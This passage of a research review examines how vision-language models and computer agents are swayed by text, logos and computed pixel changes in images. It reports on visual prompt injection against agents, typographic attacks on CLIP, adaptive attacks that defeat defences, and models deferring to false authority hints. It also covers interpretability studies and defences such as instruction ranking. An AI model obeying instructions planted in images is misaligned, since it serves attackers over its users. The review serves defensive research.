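The page's code also contained the instruction as ordinary text, so the browser results don't measure the effect of images alone. Cao and colleagues attribute the computer agent's lower rates to Anthropic's built-in defences. Those defences may have helped, but the computer agent did worse on Messenger, and the two agents ran different sets of test cases.

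The user's task also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when it had to reply to emails, compared with 16.67% when it only had to summarise them. Cao and colleagues conclude that an injected instruction works better when it resembles the user's task. A plausible reason is that an agent answering emails has to consider what each sender wants, so an attacker's request looks like part of the job. But an agent can also act on a request more easily in a reply than in a summary, and comparing these two tasks can't separate the two explanations.

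Putting an instruction in an image doesn't necessarily make it more effective. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave four models 1,000 adversarial prompts, most of them seeking harmful help, both as typed text and as images of that text. GPT-4o gave some harmful help for 35.6% of the typed prompts but only 7.7% of the images. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 46.6% and 16.4%. For Mistral Large 3 and a small Qwen3-VL model, the images worked almost as well as the typed text. The experiment tested whether models would refuse the prompts, not whether the text could divert them from a user's task, so it is only indirect evidence about injection.

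### Computed pixel changes

Attackers can also influence a model with pixel changes so slight that people see an ordinary picture. To do this, they have to control the image's pixels and usually need the internal values of some model to calculate the changes, whereas someone planting readable text may need only to send an email or buy an advertisement.

That model doesn't have to be the target. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) calculated their changes to the pictures with publicly available image encoders, including versions of CLIP, then tested the pictures on commercial models. They altered each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one test, they tried to make the models produce a set sentence instead of a caption, and in the other, to make them answer "None of the above" to every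 question.

| Model | Set sentence | Set answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

The caption results are weaker than they look because Ding and colleagues counted an output as a success if another model scored its similarity to the set sentence above 0.3. GPT-4o's average was only 0.34. A caption that merely mentioned the attacker's words might have passed, although mentioning an instruction isn't obeying it. In the question test, GPT-4o averaged 0.82, so its successful outputs must have matched the set answer almost exactly. Even then, the attack produced a wrong answer, which doesn't show that the model would carry out a command.

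In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put small computed patches on the screens of openly available computer agents and ran 600 cases. The attacks' success rate was 84.5% when judged by the model's output, 47.0% when judged by the action that software produced from that output, and 20.3% when judged by a real effect on the computer. In this experiment, judging by the output alone would have overstated the rate of real effects about fourfold.

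An attack can also change how a model answers without making it abandon the question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, hid patterns in pictures that made models answer with a chosen tone or political slant. The answers still fitted the picture and the user's question, so a user may not notice the attack, which would be obvious if the model ignored the question. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that the patterns worked even on models that couldn't read text in images, and at least as well as visible written instructions.

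Software that reads the text in an image can look for written instructions, even fairly faint ones, but a computed pattern may contain no text. In their review of defences, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite a comparison in which some detectors caught explicit instructions but mostly missed imperceptible changes. Limiting what an agent may do can help against both kinds of attack. For example, Cao and colleagues suggest that a computer could require extra verification before an agent deletes files.

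### Current success rates

Developers report much lower rates for their recent models. In OpenAI's tests, malicious instructions in material an agent was processing succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time against the three GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of such attacks.

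Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

None of these figures separates instructions in images from those in other material. The closest comes from a test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, as an agent using a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the rate of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance, that rate would have reached about 95% after 15 attempts, so some attacks must have kept failing while others succeeded quickly.

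Success rates also depend on what the tester counts. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten settings and succeeds once in each, the attack succeeds in 1% of attempts but 100% of settings. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% when it added improved safeguards. Those percentages count individual attacks, so they look much lower than the share of settings with at least one success would.

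An attacker who knows the defence can still succeed far more often. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues revised their notices using feedback from each defence, about 92% of attacks succeeded on average. The agents, defences and attacks differed from those in the developers' tests, so this result doesn't contradict the developers' figures, but it shows that a low success rate for fixed attacks may not hold once attackers adapt.

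### Does official styling add force?

No published experiment appears to have compared how often models obey the same injected instruction when it appears in a plain box, a system dialog or a notice with a company's logo. Such a test would need the same controls as the masthead experiments, including an invented company's logo.

Even a genuine logo shows only who wrote an instruction, not whether the user wants the agent to follow it. If a traveller asks an agent to compare fares, an airline has no right to redirect the agent to another task, even if its notice is authentic. The logo matters more when the traveller has asked the agent to sign in to an account with the airline, because then the agent needs to know whether the sign-in request is genuine.

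The surgical study comes closest to testing official styling. On ten clips with visible bleeding, the researchers compared their standard caption, which denied the bleeding, with a version that looked like a readout from the operating equipment. The table shows how often each model correctly reported bleeding:

| Model | No caption | Standard caption | Equipment style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% |
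| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The equipment style didn't mislead any model more than the standard caption did. But the standard caption already sounded like the output of an automatic detection system, and the researchers had designed the equipment version to be less conspicuous. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of styling from the effect of visibility. It also tested false evidence rather than instructions.

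Cao and colleagues suggest that the computer agents resisted the BBC attacks partly because pop-ups are unusual on that site, which made them look less credible. This is a guess, because the user's task on the BBC page also differed from those on the other sites. The browser agents attempted the attacker's task on nearly all the BBC pages, so an unusual pop-up didn't deter every agent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues point out that VPI-Bench didn't systematically compare pop-up designs. Their own six designs all resemble normal website notices, so comparing them can't show how much that resemblance influences agents.

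Official styling plausibly makes an injected instruction more effective, but nobody has measured the combined effect. In Dessai's experiment, an "official" heading made models adopt an answer more often even though the prompt had told them to ignore it. Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A logo on a pop-up can amount to such a claim, although that finding didn't specifically concern images. Styling could also backfire if it looks out of place. In the surgical study, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that the caption didn't match the video.

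## Where in the network do these cues take effect?

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that Liao and Cao examined most closely, an outlet's name begins to change the credibility answer about two thirds of the way through the language model. In CLIP, written words mislead the image encoder largely through a few components in its later layers. These results come from separate studies, and nobody has yet traced a logo's effect from the pixels to the credibility answer.

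### Finding information and testing its effect

A language model keeps a vector for every word and visual token, and each layer updates those vectors. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers. It computes the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position, just after the question, so Liao and Cao looked for the outlet's effect there.

A linear probe predicts a property, such as whether an outlet is reputable, from one of these vectors, h. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

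prediction = w · h + b

If the predictions are right for new images, the vector contains information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

Activation patching tests whether it does. A researcher runs the model on two images, a donor and a recipient, then repeats the recipient's run with one vector replaced by the donor's. The transfer, T, measures how far the answer moves towards the donor's:

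T = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

For example, the *National Enquirer* pages averaged −4.59 in log-odds and the *Daily Mail* pages +1.48. If copying a vector from a *Mail* run into an *Enquirer* run raises the score to −2.34, the transfer is 2.25 / 6.07, or 0.37. A transfer of 0 means the copied vector did not change the score, and 1 means it raised the score to that of the run it came from.

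A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a vector into simpler parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, d, and approximates each vector as a sum in which nearly all of the strengths, f, are zero:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction is called a feature. If a feature is active mainly on pages from reputable newspapers, a researcher can add or subtract some of it, which is called steering, and see whether the model's answer changes.

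### A probe that worked too well

Liao and Cao first trained probes to separate the four highly rated outlets from the four tabloids. The probes did this perfectly at every layer, including the first, which would suggest that the model recognises a reputable source almost immediately.

To check the original probes, Liao and Cao gave the outlets random labels and trained new probes to predict them. The new probes were right 64% of the time on average. Liao and Cao concluded that the original probes could have succeeded by recognising the outlets' names, without any information about the outlets' reputations.

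Layout may be a better explanation. The original probes also did very well on outlets left out of their training, whose names they couldn't have memorised. But the two groups of outlets had different page styles, so a probe could classify a new outlet by its layout.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict each page's credibility score, again testing it on outlets it hadn't seen. It worked best at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in the scores. Layout can't account for all of that, because guessing each outlet's score from the average of the other three outlets in its group would explain about 49%.

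### Layers 19 to 21

For the patching test, Liao and Cao copied the vector at the last position from *Daily Mail* pages into runs on *National Enquirer* pages with the same articles. Both newspapers had the tabloid layout, so layout couldn't cause the difference. The last column applies each transfer to the two newspapers' average scores:

| Layer | Transfer | Resulting score for the *Enquirer* |
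|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 | −4.41 |
| 18 | 0.05 | −4.29 |
| 19 | 0.37 | −2.34 |
| 20 | 0.54 | −1.31 |
| 21 | 0.85 | +0.57 |
| 24 | 0.90 | +0.87 |
| 28 | 1.00 | +1.48 |

By layer 21, the copied vector is enough to turn a No into a Yes. Liao and Cao conclude that the model forms its credibility judgment in layers 19 to 21. That is possible, but patching the last position shows only when the outlet's effect arrives there. The model could have worked out the outlet's reputation earlier, in the vectors for the masthead, and moved the result to the last position at layer 19. The transfer of 1.00 at layer 28 is expected, because by then the answer depends only on the last position's vector.

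The starting point also seems to vary. In another of their patching tests, the transfer was already 0.46 at layer 18.

InternVL3-8B, which also has 28 layers, gave a similar result. The transfer was zero at 57% of the model's depth, 0.48 at 64% and 0.53 at 68%, which is the depth of layer 19 in Qwen. Both models' developers started from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the two models may have inherited the similar depth. Liao and Cao instead treat the result as confirmation from an independently trained model family.

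### Why the brand outweighs the evidence

The outlet's name could outweigh the sourcing because it has a privileged route to the answer or because it produces a larger signal on the same route. To find out which, Liao and Cao patched activations between pages that differed only in the outlet, then between pages that differed only in the sourcing. Across layers 19 to 21, the average transfer was 0.76 for the outlet and 0.75 for the sourcing (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.03 to +0.05).

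The pages differed by 10.4 in log-odds in the outlet test and by 3.6 in the sourcing test. The copied vector would carry about 76% of the outlet difference (7.9) and 75% of the sourcing difference (2.7). Liao and Cao conclude that the two cues share a pathway and that the brand outweighs the sourcing because its signal is larger.

The results are good evidence against a special late route for the brand, but weaker evidence for a single shared mechanism. Every influence on the answer must eventually pass through the last position, so two separate mechanisms that reached it at the same layers would produce the same transfers.

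Research on written text gives some support to the idea that source credibility and cited evidence share a mechanism. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes steering tests in which Qwen and Llama language models answered questions about colours. A steering direction derived from differences in source credibility also worked on prompts that differed in the evidence they cited, and vice versa. If vision-language models are similar, a masthead and a well-sourced article may have partly the same effect inside the model.

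### Turning the brand effect down

Liao and Cao trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors at layer 20. It represented each vector with 32 of its 28,672 features. A "reputable" feature was most active for *The New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and a "tabloid" feature for the *Enquirer*, *The Sun* and the *Mirror*. Adding the tabloid feature to *New York Times* pages lowered their score by up to 3.63, while adding the reputable feature to *Enquirer* pages raised theirs by up to 1.62. Four more autoencoders, trained from different random starting points, also had features that separated reputable outlets from tabloids, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single training run.

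The researchers then used the tabloid feature to reduce the outlet's influence. They added it to every page from highly rated outlets and left the tabloids' pages unchanged. On poorly sourced articles, the gap in average score between the two groups shrank by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. The highly rated outlets' average on these articles fell from +1.58 to −0.76, which lowered the probability of a Yes from 83% to 32%.

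After steering, the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. If that share applies to the highly rated outlets, whose original sourcing effect was 3.29, steering would have penalised their well-sourced articles more (about 3.2 points) than their poorly sourced ones (2.3 points).

Liao and Cao call the method selective because the tabloids' scores stayed the same, but they didn't steer those pages. To use the method this way, someone would first have to decide which outlets the model trusts too much.

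Steering also can't correct individual errors. The model rates the *Daily Mail* above the *Mirror*, contrary to Media Bias/Fact Check, and lowering trust in all the reputable outlets doesn't change that. At a much higher steering strength, the gap between the groups almost disappeared, falling to 0.23. The model would then barely distinguish Reuters from a tabloid, even though most of the original difference was warranted.

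Steering the feature also lowered the scores of four reputable outlets that Liao and Cao hadn't used to find it: NPR, the Associated Press, Al Jazeera and PBS NewsHour. Each unit of steering had 61% as much effect on their scores as on those of the original outlets. This shows that the feature isn't tied to the original names, but it may not be specific to credibility. A feature that made the model more likely to answer No to any question would also lower the new outlets' scores. Liao and Cao don't report steering the model on an unrelated yes-or-no question, which would test this.

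### Authority in language models

Studies of language models show that where an authority cue takes effect varies with the model and the task. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models medical exam questions with a hint that attributed a wrong answer to a medical student, a resident or a physician. They calculated which answer each layer's vector favoured. When the hint came from a physician, the wrong answer took a lasting lead at layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (about 53% of the model's depth), layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (about 67%) and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B (about 81%).

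Joswin and colleagues argue that the physician's hint erases the right answer from the model. They trained probes to detect the right answer using questions without hints, then tested them on questions where the hint had changed the model's answer. In Gemma, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

"Erases" is too strong, because the probes were trained only on vectors from questions without hints and would miss a right answer that the model stored in a different form. In one of the researchers' examples, Gemma worked out the correct test results for a patient, then picked the physician's option, which contradicted them. The correct information was still in the model, but Gemma didn't use it to choose its answer.

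The researchers also measured how the hint changed the vector for each question. Adding that change to the vector for the same question without a hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the switched answers. Adding the average change across questions had almost no effect, which they take as evidence that no general "trust more" direction exists. A simpler explanation is that the hint has already shifted the vector toward a particular letter by that layer. Averaging over questions with hints for A, B, C and D would cancel most of those shifts.

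Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, did find general directions. They compared trivia prompts in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer with neutral ones, and averaged the difference in the model's vectors. Removing that direction, v, takes one step:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Removing the source direction made models in three families 65 to 80 percentage points less likely to follow the source. It had much less effect when a user who claimed to be an expert endorsed the same answer. In Qwen3.5-27B, for example, it lowered agreement with the source by 69.6 points and agreement with the user by 16.8. Removing a direction derived from the user's claims lowered agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6. So a model can process different kinds of authority in partly separate ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

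Gemma-4 was an exception. One direction in its vectors indicated whether a source had endorsed an answer, but changing the vectors along that direction didn't reliably change what the model did. A researcher who had used only a probe would have mistaken that direction for the cause of the model's behavior.

### The parts of CLIP that respond to writing

The typographic attacks described earlier take effect before any language model is involved. Each layer of CLIP's image encoder contains several attention heads, which copy information between patches and into an extra vector called the class token. This vector becomes the summary of the image that CLIP compares with captions.

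In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the class token at each layer, using photographs with a misleading word printed on them. Information about the object built up gradually through the encoder, while information about the word was weak at first and then rose sharply in the second half.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image patches fell on the text. They then switched the heads off one at a time, in order of this share, and kept a head off only if doing so improved accuracy on photographs with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point.

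Switching a head off meant blocking its output to the class token and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The search selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder and 26 of 576 in the largest. Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words by 17 to 22 percentage points across five encoders.

The heads help cause the errors. The attacks became less effective when Hufe and colleagues weakened the selected heads' attention to the patches in steps, and more effective when they strengthened it.

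The search needs labelled photographs and many rounds of testing. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found a much faster method, which they published in July. They drew random directions in each head's output and calculated how much each patch contributed to them:

contribution = attention to the patch × (patch's value − head's average value)

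If a head gives 20% of its attention to a patch with a value of 3 along some direction, and the head's average value is 1, the patch contributes 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. A head whose positive contributions come mostly from patches with text is probably responding to writing. The whole search took less than a minute per encoder.

In November, the same group published a method that doesn't need labels or added text, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on each head, then looked at which images activated each feature. A feature for cats responds to images that look alike, whereas a feature for writing responds to a mixture of book covers, road signs and watermarks. Heads whose features respond to unusually dissimilar images are therefore likely to process text.

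These are average accuracies across the five encoders, as measured by Liu and colleagues:

| How the heads were found | Collected typographic attacks | Text edited into photographs | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads switched off | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Attention to text, then a search (2025) | 66.1% | 71.4% | 81.3% |
| Random directions (July 2026) | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
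| Dissimilar images (November 2026) | 69.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

The November method was slightly less accurate than the July method on these tests. It also takes more preparation, since it involves training the networks before looking for the heads. But it needs only ordinary, unlabelled photographs to choose the heads. Its best result was a gain of 46.9 percentage points, from 39.4% to 86.2%, for one encoder on a small set of photographs with sticky notes. The average gain on that set was 36.8 points.

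Liu and colleagues report an average loss of up to 1% on ordinary photographs, but the largest encoder lost 3.3 points. They reduced that loss to 0.4 points by switching a head off only when its output was stronger than is usual for images without text, but this also removed some of the protection.

Choosing the right heads matters in CLIP. Switching off the same number of random heads from the same late layers changed accuracy on photographs with added text by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the encoder.

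### The cost to ordinary reading

Switching off these heads also makes CLIP worse at reading text when it is supposed to. Hufe and colleagues tested their altered encoders on pictures of words, and accuracy fell by 9 to 31 percentage points. The smallest encoder dropped from 55.5% to 25.0% on the easier version of the test. The researchers therefore recommend their method only where misleading text is a greater danger than lost reading ability. In one medical test, for example, misleading words lowered a CLIP-based skin cancer classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads restored it to 81.4%.

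Neither study by Liu and colleagues measured this drawback in CLIP. The heads in the November study seem to respond to the general look of writing. Scrambled letters and real words produced similar rankings of the heads, with a correlation of 0.98 in the smallest encoder and 0.79 in a larger one. Switching these heads off is therefore unlikely to remove only misleading words.

The method also improves complete vision-language models much less. In Liu and colleagues' July tests, average accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.2% to 49.8% for Gemma3-12B. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy barely changed. In a comparison from the November study, randomly chosen heads worked almost as well as the selected ones on the easy and medium questions.

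Hufe and colleagues had expected this problem. Their method keeps text out of CLIP's class token, but many vision-language models pass the vectors for all the patches to the language model, which can still read the text from them. This is partly an advantage for a model that reads news pages, since blocking text completely would also stop it from reading the article.

### The gap between logo and verdict

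The CLIP studies explain part of how writing changes what an encoder recognises, and Liao and Cao's study explains part of how an outlet's identity changes a judgment, but neither explains the other effect. CLIP's text heads respond to scrambled letters much as they do to words, so they can't be where a model stores the difference between Reuters and the *National Enquirer*. Patching the last position of a language model doesn't show how the encoder recognised the masthead.

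Even less is known about logos without words. The CLIP studies looked for heads that respond to writing, and Liao and Cao's main patching test used the newspapers' written names. A swoosh or a crest might reach the language model through different heads and affect the answer at a different layer.

Researchers could look for the missing steps by patching only the visual tokens that cover the masthead, one layer of the language model at a time. The patch would stop changing the answer at the layer where the outlet's identity had already moved to other positions. Researchers could then switch off groups of attention heads in the same model's encoder to find those whose removal reduces the gap between outlets without making the model worse at answering questions about the article. Repeating both tests with a wordless logo would show whether the model processes names and symbols through the same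 layers and heads.

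## Can prompts or training make models weigh cues correctly?

Prompts and training can make a model rely less on a cue, but no study has shown that they make it give the cue the right weight. One instruction removed most of the effect of a news outlet's name in one model, while similar instructions barely helped in other experiments. Training has taught models when to read the text in an image and whose instructions to follow, but these skills are related to weighing authority cues rather than the same as it.

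### What correct weighing means

A model should ignore a cue that is irrelevant to the question, such as a medical symbol on a photograph when the user asks the person's age. If the cue is relevant, the model should change its answer only as much as the evidence justifies. In the earlier invented examples, a logo justified a shift of 1.10 in log-odds before forgers copied it widely and only 0.12 afterwards. A check of the item's origin that let through one fake in a thousand justified a shift of 6.80.

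Suppressing every cue fails this test, because a model that ignored all logos would throw away the 1.10 and perhaps the 6.80.

### Telling a model to ignore the outlet

Liao and Cao told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore which outlet published it. On poorly sourced articles, the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets shrank by 89%, from 5.79 to 0.65, and the Source-Override Index fell from 1.79 to 0.05. Steering the model's internal values reduced the same gap by only 41%.

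The instruction also made the model much harsher. Poorly sourced articles from trusted outlets fell from +1.58 to −6.67, which cut the probability of a Yes from 83% to about 0.1%. For these outlets, the effect of good sourcing rose from 3.29 to 8.02, so their well-sourced articles must have scored about +1.35, or 79%.

Removing the outlet's influence is right for a user who wants to know only how well an article supports its claims. It looks like an overcorrection for a user deciding whether to believe the article, because an outlet's record is real evidence and the model now almost ignored it. Taken literally, the new log-odds also mean that good sourcing multiplied the odds of credibility by about 3,000, compared with 27 before. That is hard to justify when both versions of each article stated the same facts and reputable newspapers sometimes quote anonymous sources.

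These log-odds don't measure the model's real confidence. To tell correction from overcorrection, an experimenter would need to compare the model's probabilities with how often such articles are true, using articles whose accuracy is known. A milder prompt that asks the model to treat the outlet's record as one piece of evidence among several would also be worth trying.

### Prompts for shopping agents and judges

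Allouah and colleagues tried two changes to their shopping prompt. The first told the agent not to be influenced by a product's position on the page. The second added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows the effect of the "Overall Pick" tag, in log-odds, when they repeated their experiment in September 2025:

| Model | Usual prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
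|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.009 | 0.686 | −0.010 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.786 | 0.582 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.183 | 1.482 | 0.285 |

Neither prompt instructed the agent to ignore the tag, but the first instructed it to judge products by their description, price, ratings, reviews "and perhaps tags". The word "perhaps" may explain why the tag lost about 30% of its effect. The same prompt was no better at reducing the effect it targeted, the advantage of the top row, which fell by 9% for GPT-4.1, 17% for Claude and 36% for Gemini.

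Mentioning the user's budget almost eliminated the tag's effect, but the agents also gave 45% to 75% less weight to star ratings. That may suit someone who mainly wants a low price, but it doesn't show that the agents had become better at judging how much weight the tag deserved.

Hwang and colleagues warned GPT-4.1-mini, which was scoring AI-generated pictures, to disregard superficial changes that didn't affect how well a picture matched its instruction. Even with this warning, writing the instruction on the picture raised the average score by 5.3%, compared with 5.8% without the warning. Adding the words "Reference Image" raised it by 2.3% with or without the warning. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help with either kind of text.

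These prompts did almost nothing against added text, though Hwang and colleagues describe them as partly effective. The warning also lowered the average score of unaltered pictures from 1.36 to 1.27. It seems to have made the judge stricter overall without making it better at discounting the added words.

Qraitem and colleagues included a description of the added mark in the prompt. For CLIP, they proposed using software to read any text and detect any logos, then adding a description of them to the captions. For LLaVA, they asked the model itself to describe the marks. The descriptions reduced the attacks' success rate by up to 15% and helped least with graphics that contained no text.

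The apple with the "iPod" note suggests why a description can help. If every caption mentions the note, they all match it, and the best match depends on the fruit. The effect of a wordless logo is harder to offset this way, probably because a description such as "a red and white circle" doesn't capture everything the model associates with the logo.

### Why instructions work in some settings and fail in others

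An instruction to ignore a cue probably works best when the model has another basis for its decision. Liao and Cao's model still had a whole article, could recognise good sourcing, and had been told to use it. A shopping agent can likewise choose by price when its user is price-sensitive. Each of Dessai's questions had two defensible answers, so the models had little besides the official answer key to decide between them, and they often adopted the key's answer despite being told to ignore it.

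Unlike a masthead, the answer key also gave the models a complete answer. A model can judge an article without mentioning its publisher, but an answer it has already read may influence its reasoning even if it tries to start afresh. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the experiments also used different models. Under Dessai's instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the official answer far less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

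Model design also limits what a prompt can do. In CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, the image encoder never receives the user's instructions, so a prompt can change only what happens after encoding. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that does receive instructions and can represent either the object in a picture or the text on it. Instructing the encoder to ignore text made it more resistant to a wrong name pasted across the picture.

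An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing several models the same official label with and without an answer, and with and without an instruction to ignore the label. If the instruction worked only when the label came without an answer, the supplied answer would be the main obstacle to ignoring the label.

### Training on misleading pictures

Training changes the model itself, so users don't have to remember the right instruction. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) compared three ways of making CLIP ignore misleading words.

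One of them, PAINT, starts by fine-tuning the image encoder on photographs with the wrong object's name pasted on them. Because fine-tuning can damage the encoder's other abilities, PAINT then mixes the new parameters with the old ones:

θ = 0.65 · θ(original) + 0.35 · θ(fine-tuned)

Azuma and Matsui's own method, Defense-Prefix, leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. It learns a single vector that acts like an extra word before the object's name in each caption. They trained this vector on pairs of photographs, with and without a misleading word, to minimise

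L = L₀ + 3 · L₁

L₀ is the classification error on the photographs with misleading words. L₁ measures how much the prefix changes CLIP's probabilities on the unaltered photographs. Minimizing L₀ trains the prefix to resist the attack, and minimizing L₁ limits its other effects.

The third method multiplies CLIP's output by a learned matrix meant to separate what things look like from how their names are spelled. These are the average accuracies:

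| Method | Ordinary photographs | Words pasted on by computer | Real photographs with written labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned matrix | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

Of the three methods, PAINT did best on pasted words, which it had trained on, but worst on real labels. It may partly have learned what pasted text looks like. Defense-Prefix did better on real labels and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.6 percentage points.

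The ordinary tests that showed this small drop in performance asked CLIP to classify pictures, not read words, so they didn't measure any loss of reading ability. Switching off CLIP's text-sensitive attention heads, the remedy described earlier, made it worse at reading. Defense-Prefix has an advantage here because a user who wants CLIP to read can leave out the extra word. But it relies on CLIP's captions, so it can't be added directly to a chatbot that answers in free text.

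### Learning when to read

A model that ignores all text may correctly say that a car can proceed despite a misleading word in the scene, but it will have to guess the speed limit. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced RIO-Bench, which tests whether models can ignore misleading text and still read text they need in the same scenes. The researchers started with photographs that already had questions about their text, then added questions about the objects in them. Each photograph appears with and without a misleading word, giving four combinations of question type and image version.

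For questions about objects, the added word names something similar that isn't there, such as "fire hydrant" on a picture of a traffic sign. For questions about text, the researchers had a language model write a plausible wrong answer and placed it away from the text the question was about. If the signs read 617 and 619 and the added number is 300, the vision-language model has to read some of the text and ignore the rest.

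Waseda and colleagues found that recent models relied too heavily on misleading words, while defences that suppress text made models worse at reading. They also fine-tuned models on a balanced mixture of questions that require reading the text in an image and questions that require ignoring it, all with misleading words added. They report that this made the models resistant to misleading words without making them worse at reading.

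Of the existing training methods, this one is closest to what authority cues require, because the right use of the text depends on the question. But all the misleading words were added by computer, so a model could learn to ignore only text that looks pasted on, and then be misled by a real sticker. PAINT's weaker results on real labels make this a serious possibility.

RIO-Bench also has a clear right answer about which text to use. A newspaper's logo on a page of unknown origin should usually change a credibility judgment a little, and a model that has learned only to read or ignore text hasn't learned how much weight to give the logo.

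### Ranking instructions by source

Other training methods teach models whose instructions take priority. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes two for written text, StruQ and SecAlign. Their training examples contain a real instruction and some data with another instruction planted in it. StruQ trains the model to respond to the real instruction. SecAlign also uses the unwanted response, and minimises

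−log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the response to the real instruction, and y⁻ is the response to the planted one. The model being trained gives each response a probability π, and a fixed reference copy gives it a probability π₀. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻.

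*Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) extended this idea to images. Each of its 7,192 examples paired a rule from the system's operator, such as "respond in exactly three paragraphs", with a request from the user. In half of them, the request conflicted with the rule. A simple program checked each answer and rewarded the model for following the request when it was compatible with the rule, and for following the rule when it wasn't.

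The researchers trained two Qwen3-VL models on typed requests, on images of the same text, or on a mixture of both. They then tested the models on harmful requests, which the training hadn't included. The table shows how often the models complied fully. It also splits the mirrored requests into image and text, and those columns count only the images that the model decoded.

| Training | Request in an image, 4B model | Request split between image and text, 4B model | Mirrored text, 4B model | Mirrored text, 8B model |
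|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 29.0% | 11.2% | 24.3% |
| None, but with a safety prompt | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Typed requests | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% | 17.6% |
| Pictures of requests | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
| Mixture | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 15.3% |

All the trained models also received the safety prompt. The mixture clearly worked best for the smaller model, but for the larger one, the prompt alone gave a better result on mirrored text. This may be partly because the untrained model failed to decode 22.8% of the images, compared with 4.8% after mixed training. But across all images, the compliance rate was still about 8% with the prompt alone and 15% after mixed training, so training made the model better at reading this text and more likely to act on it.

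Sansoterra and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, and the decoding results suggest that reading can even improve. However, their ranking treats text in an image as part of the user's input, so it protects the operator's rules but not the user's request. On the restaurant receipt described earlier, the instruction to write a poem would have the same rank as the user's request to record the total. Protecting the user would require ranking text that somebody else wrote below the user's request.

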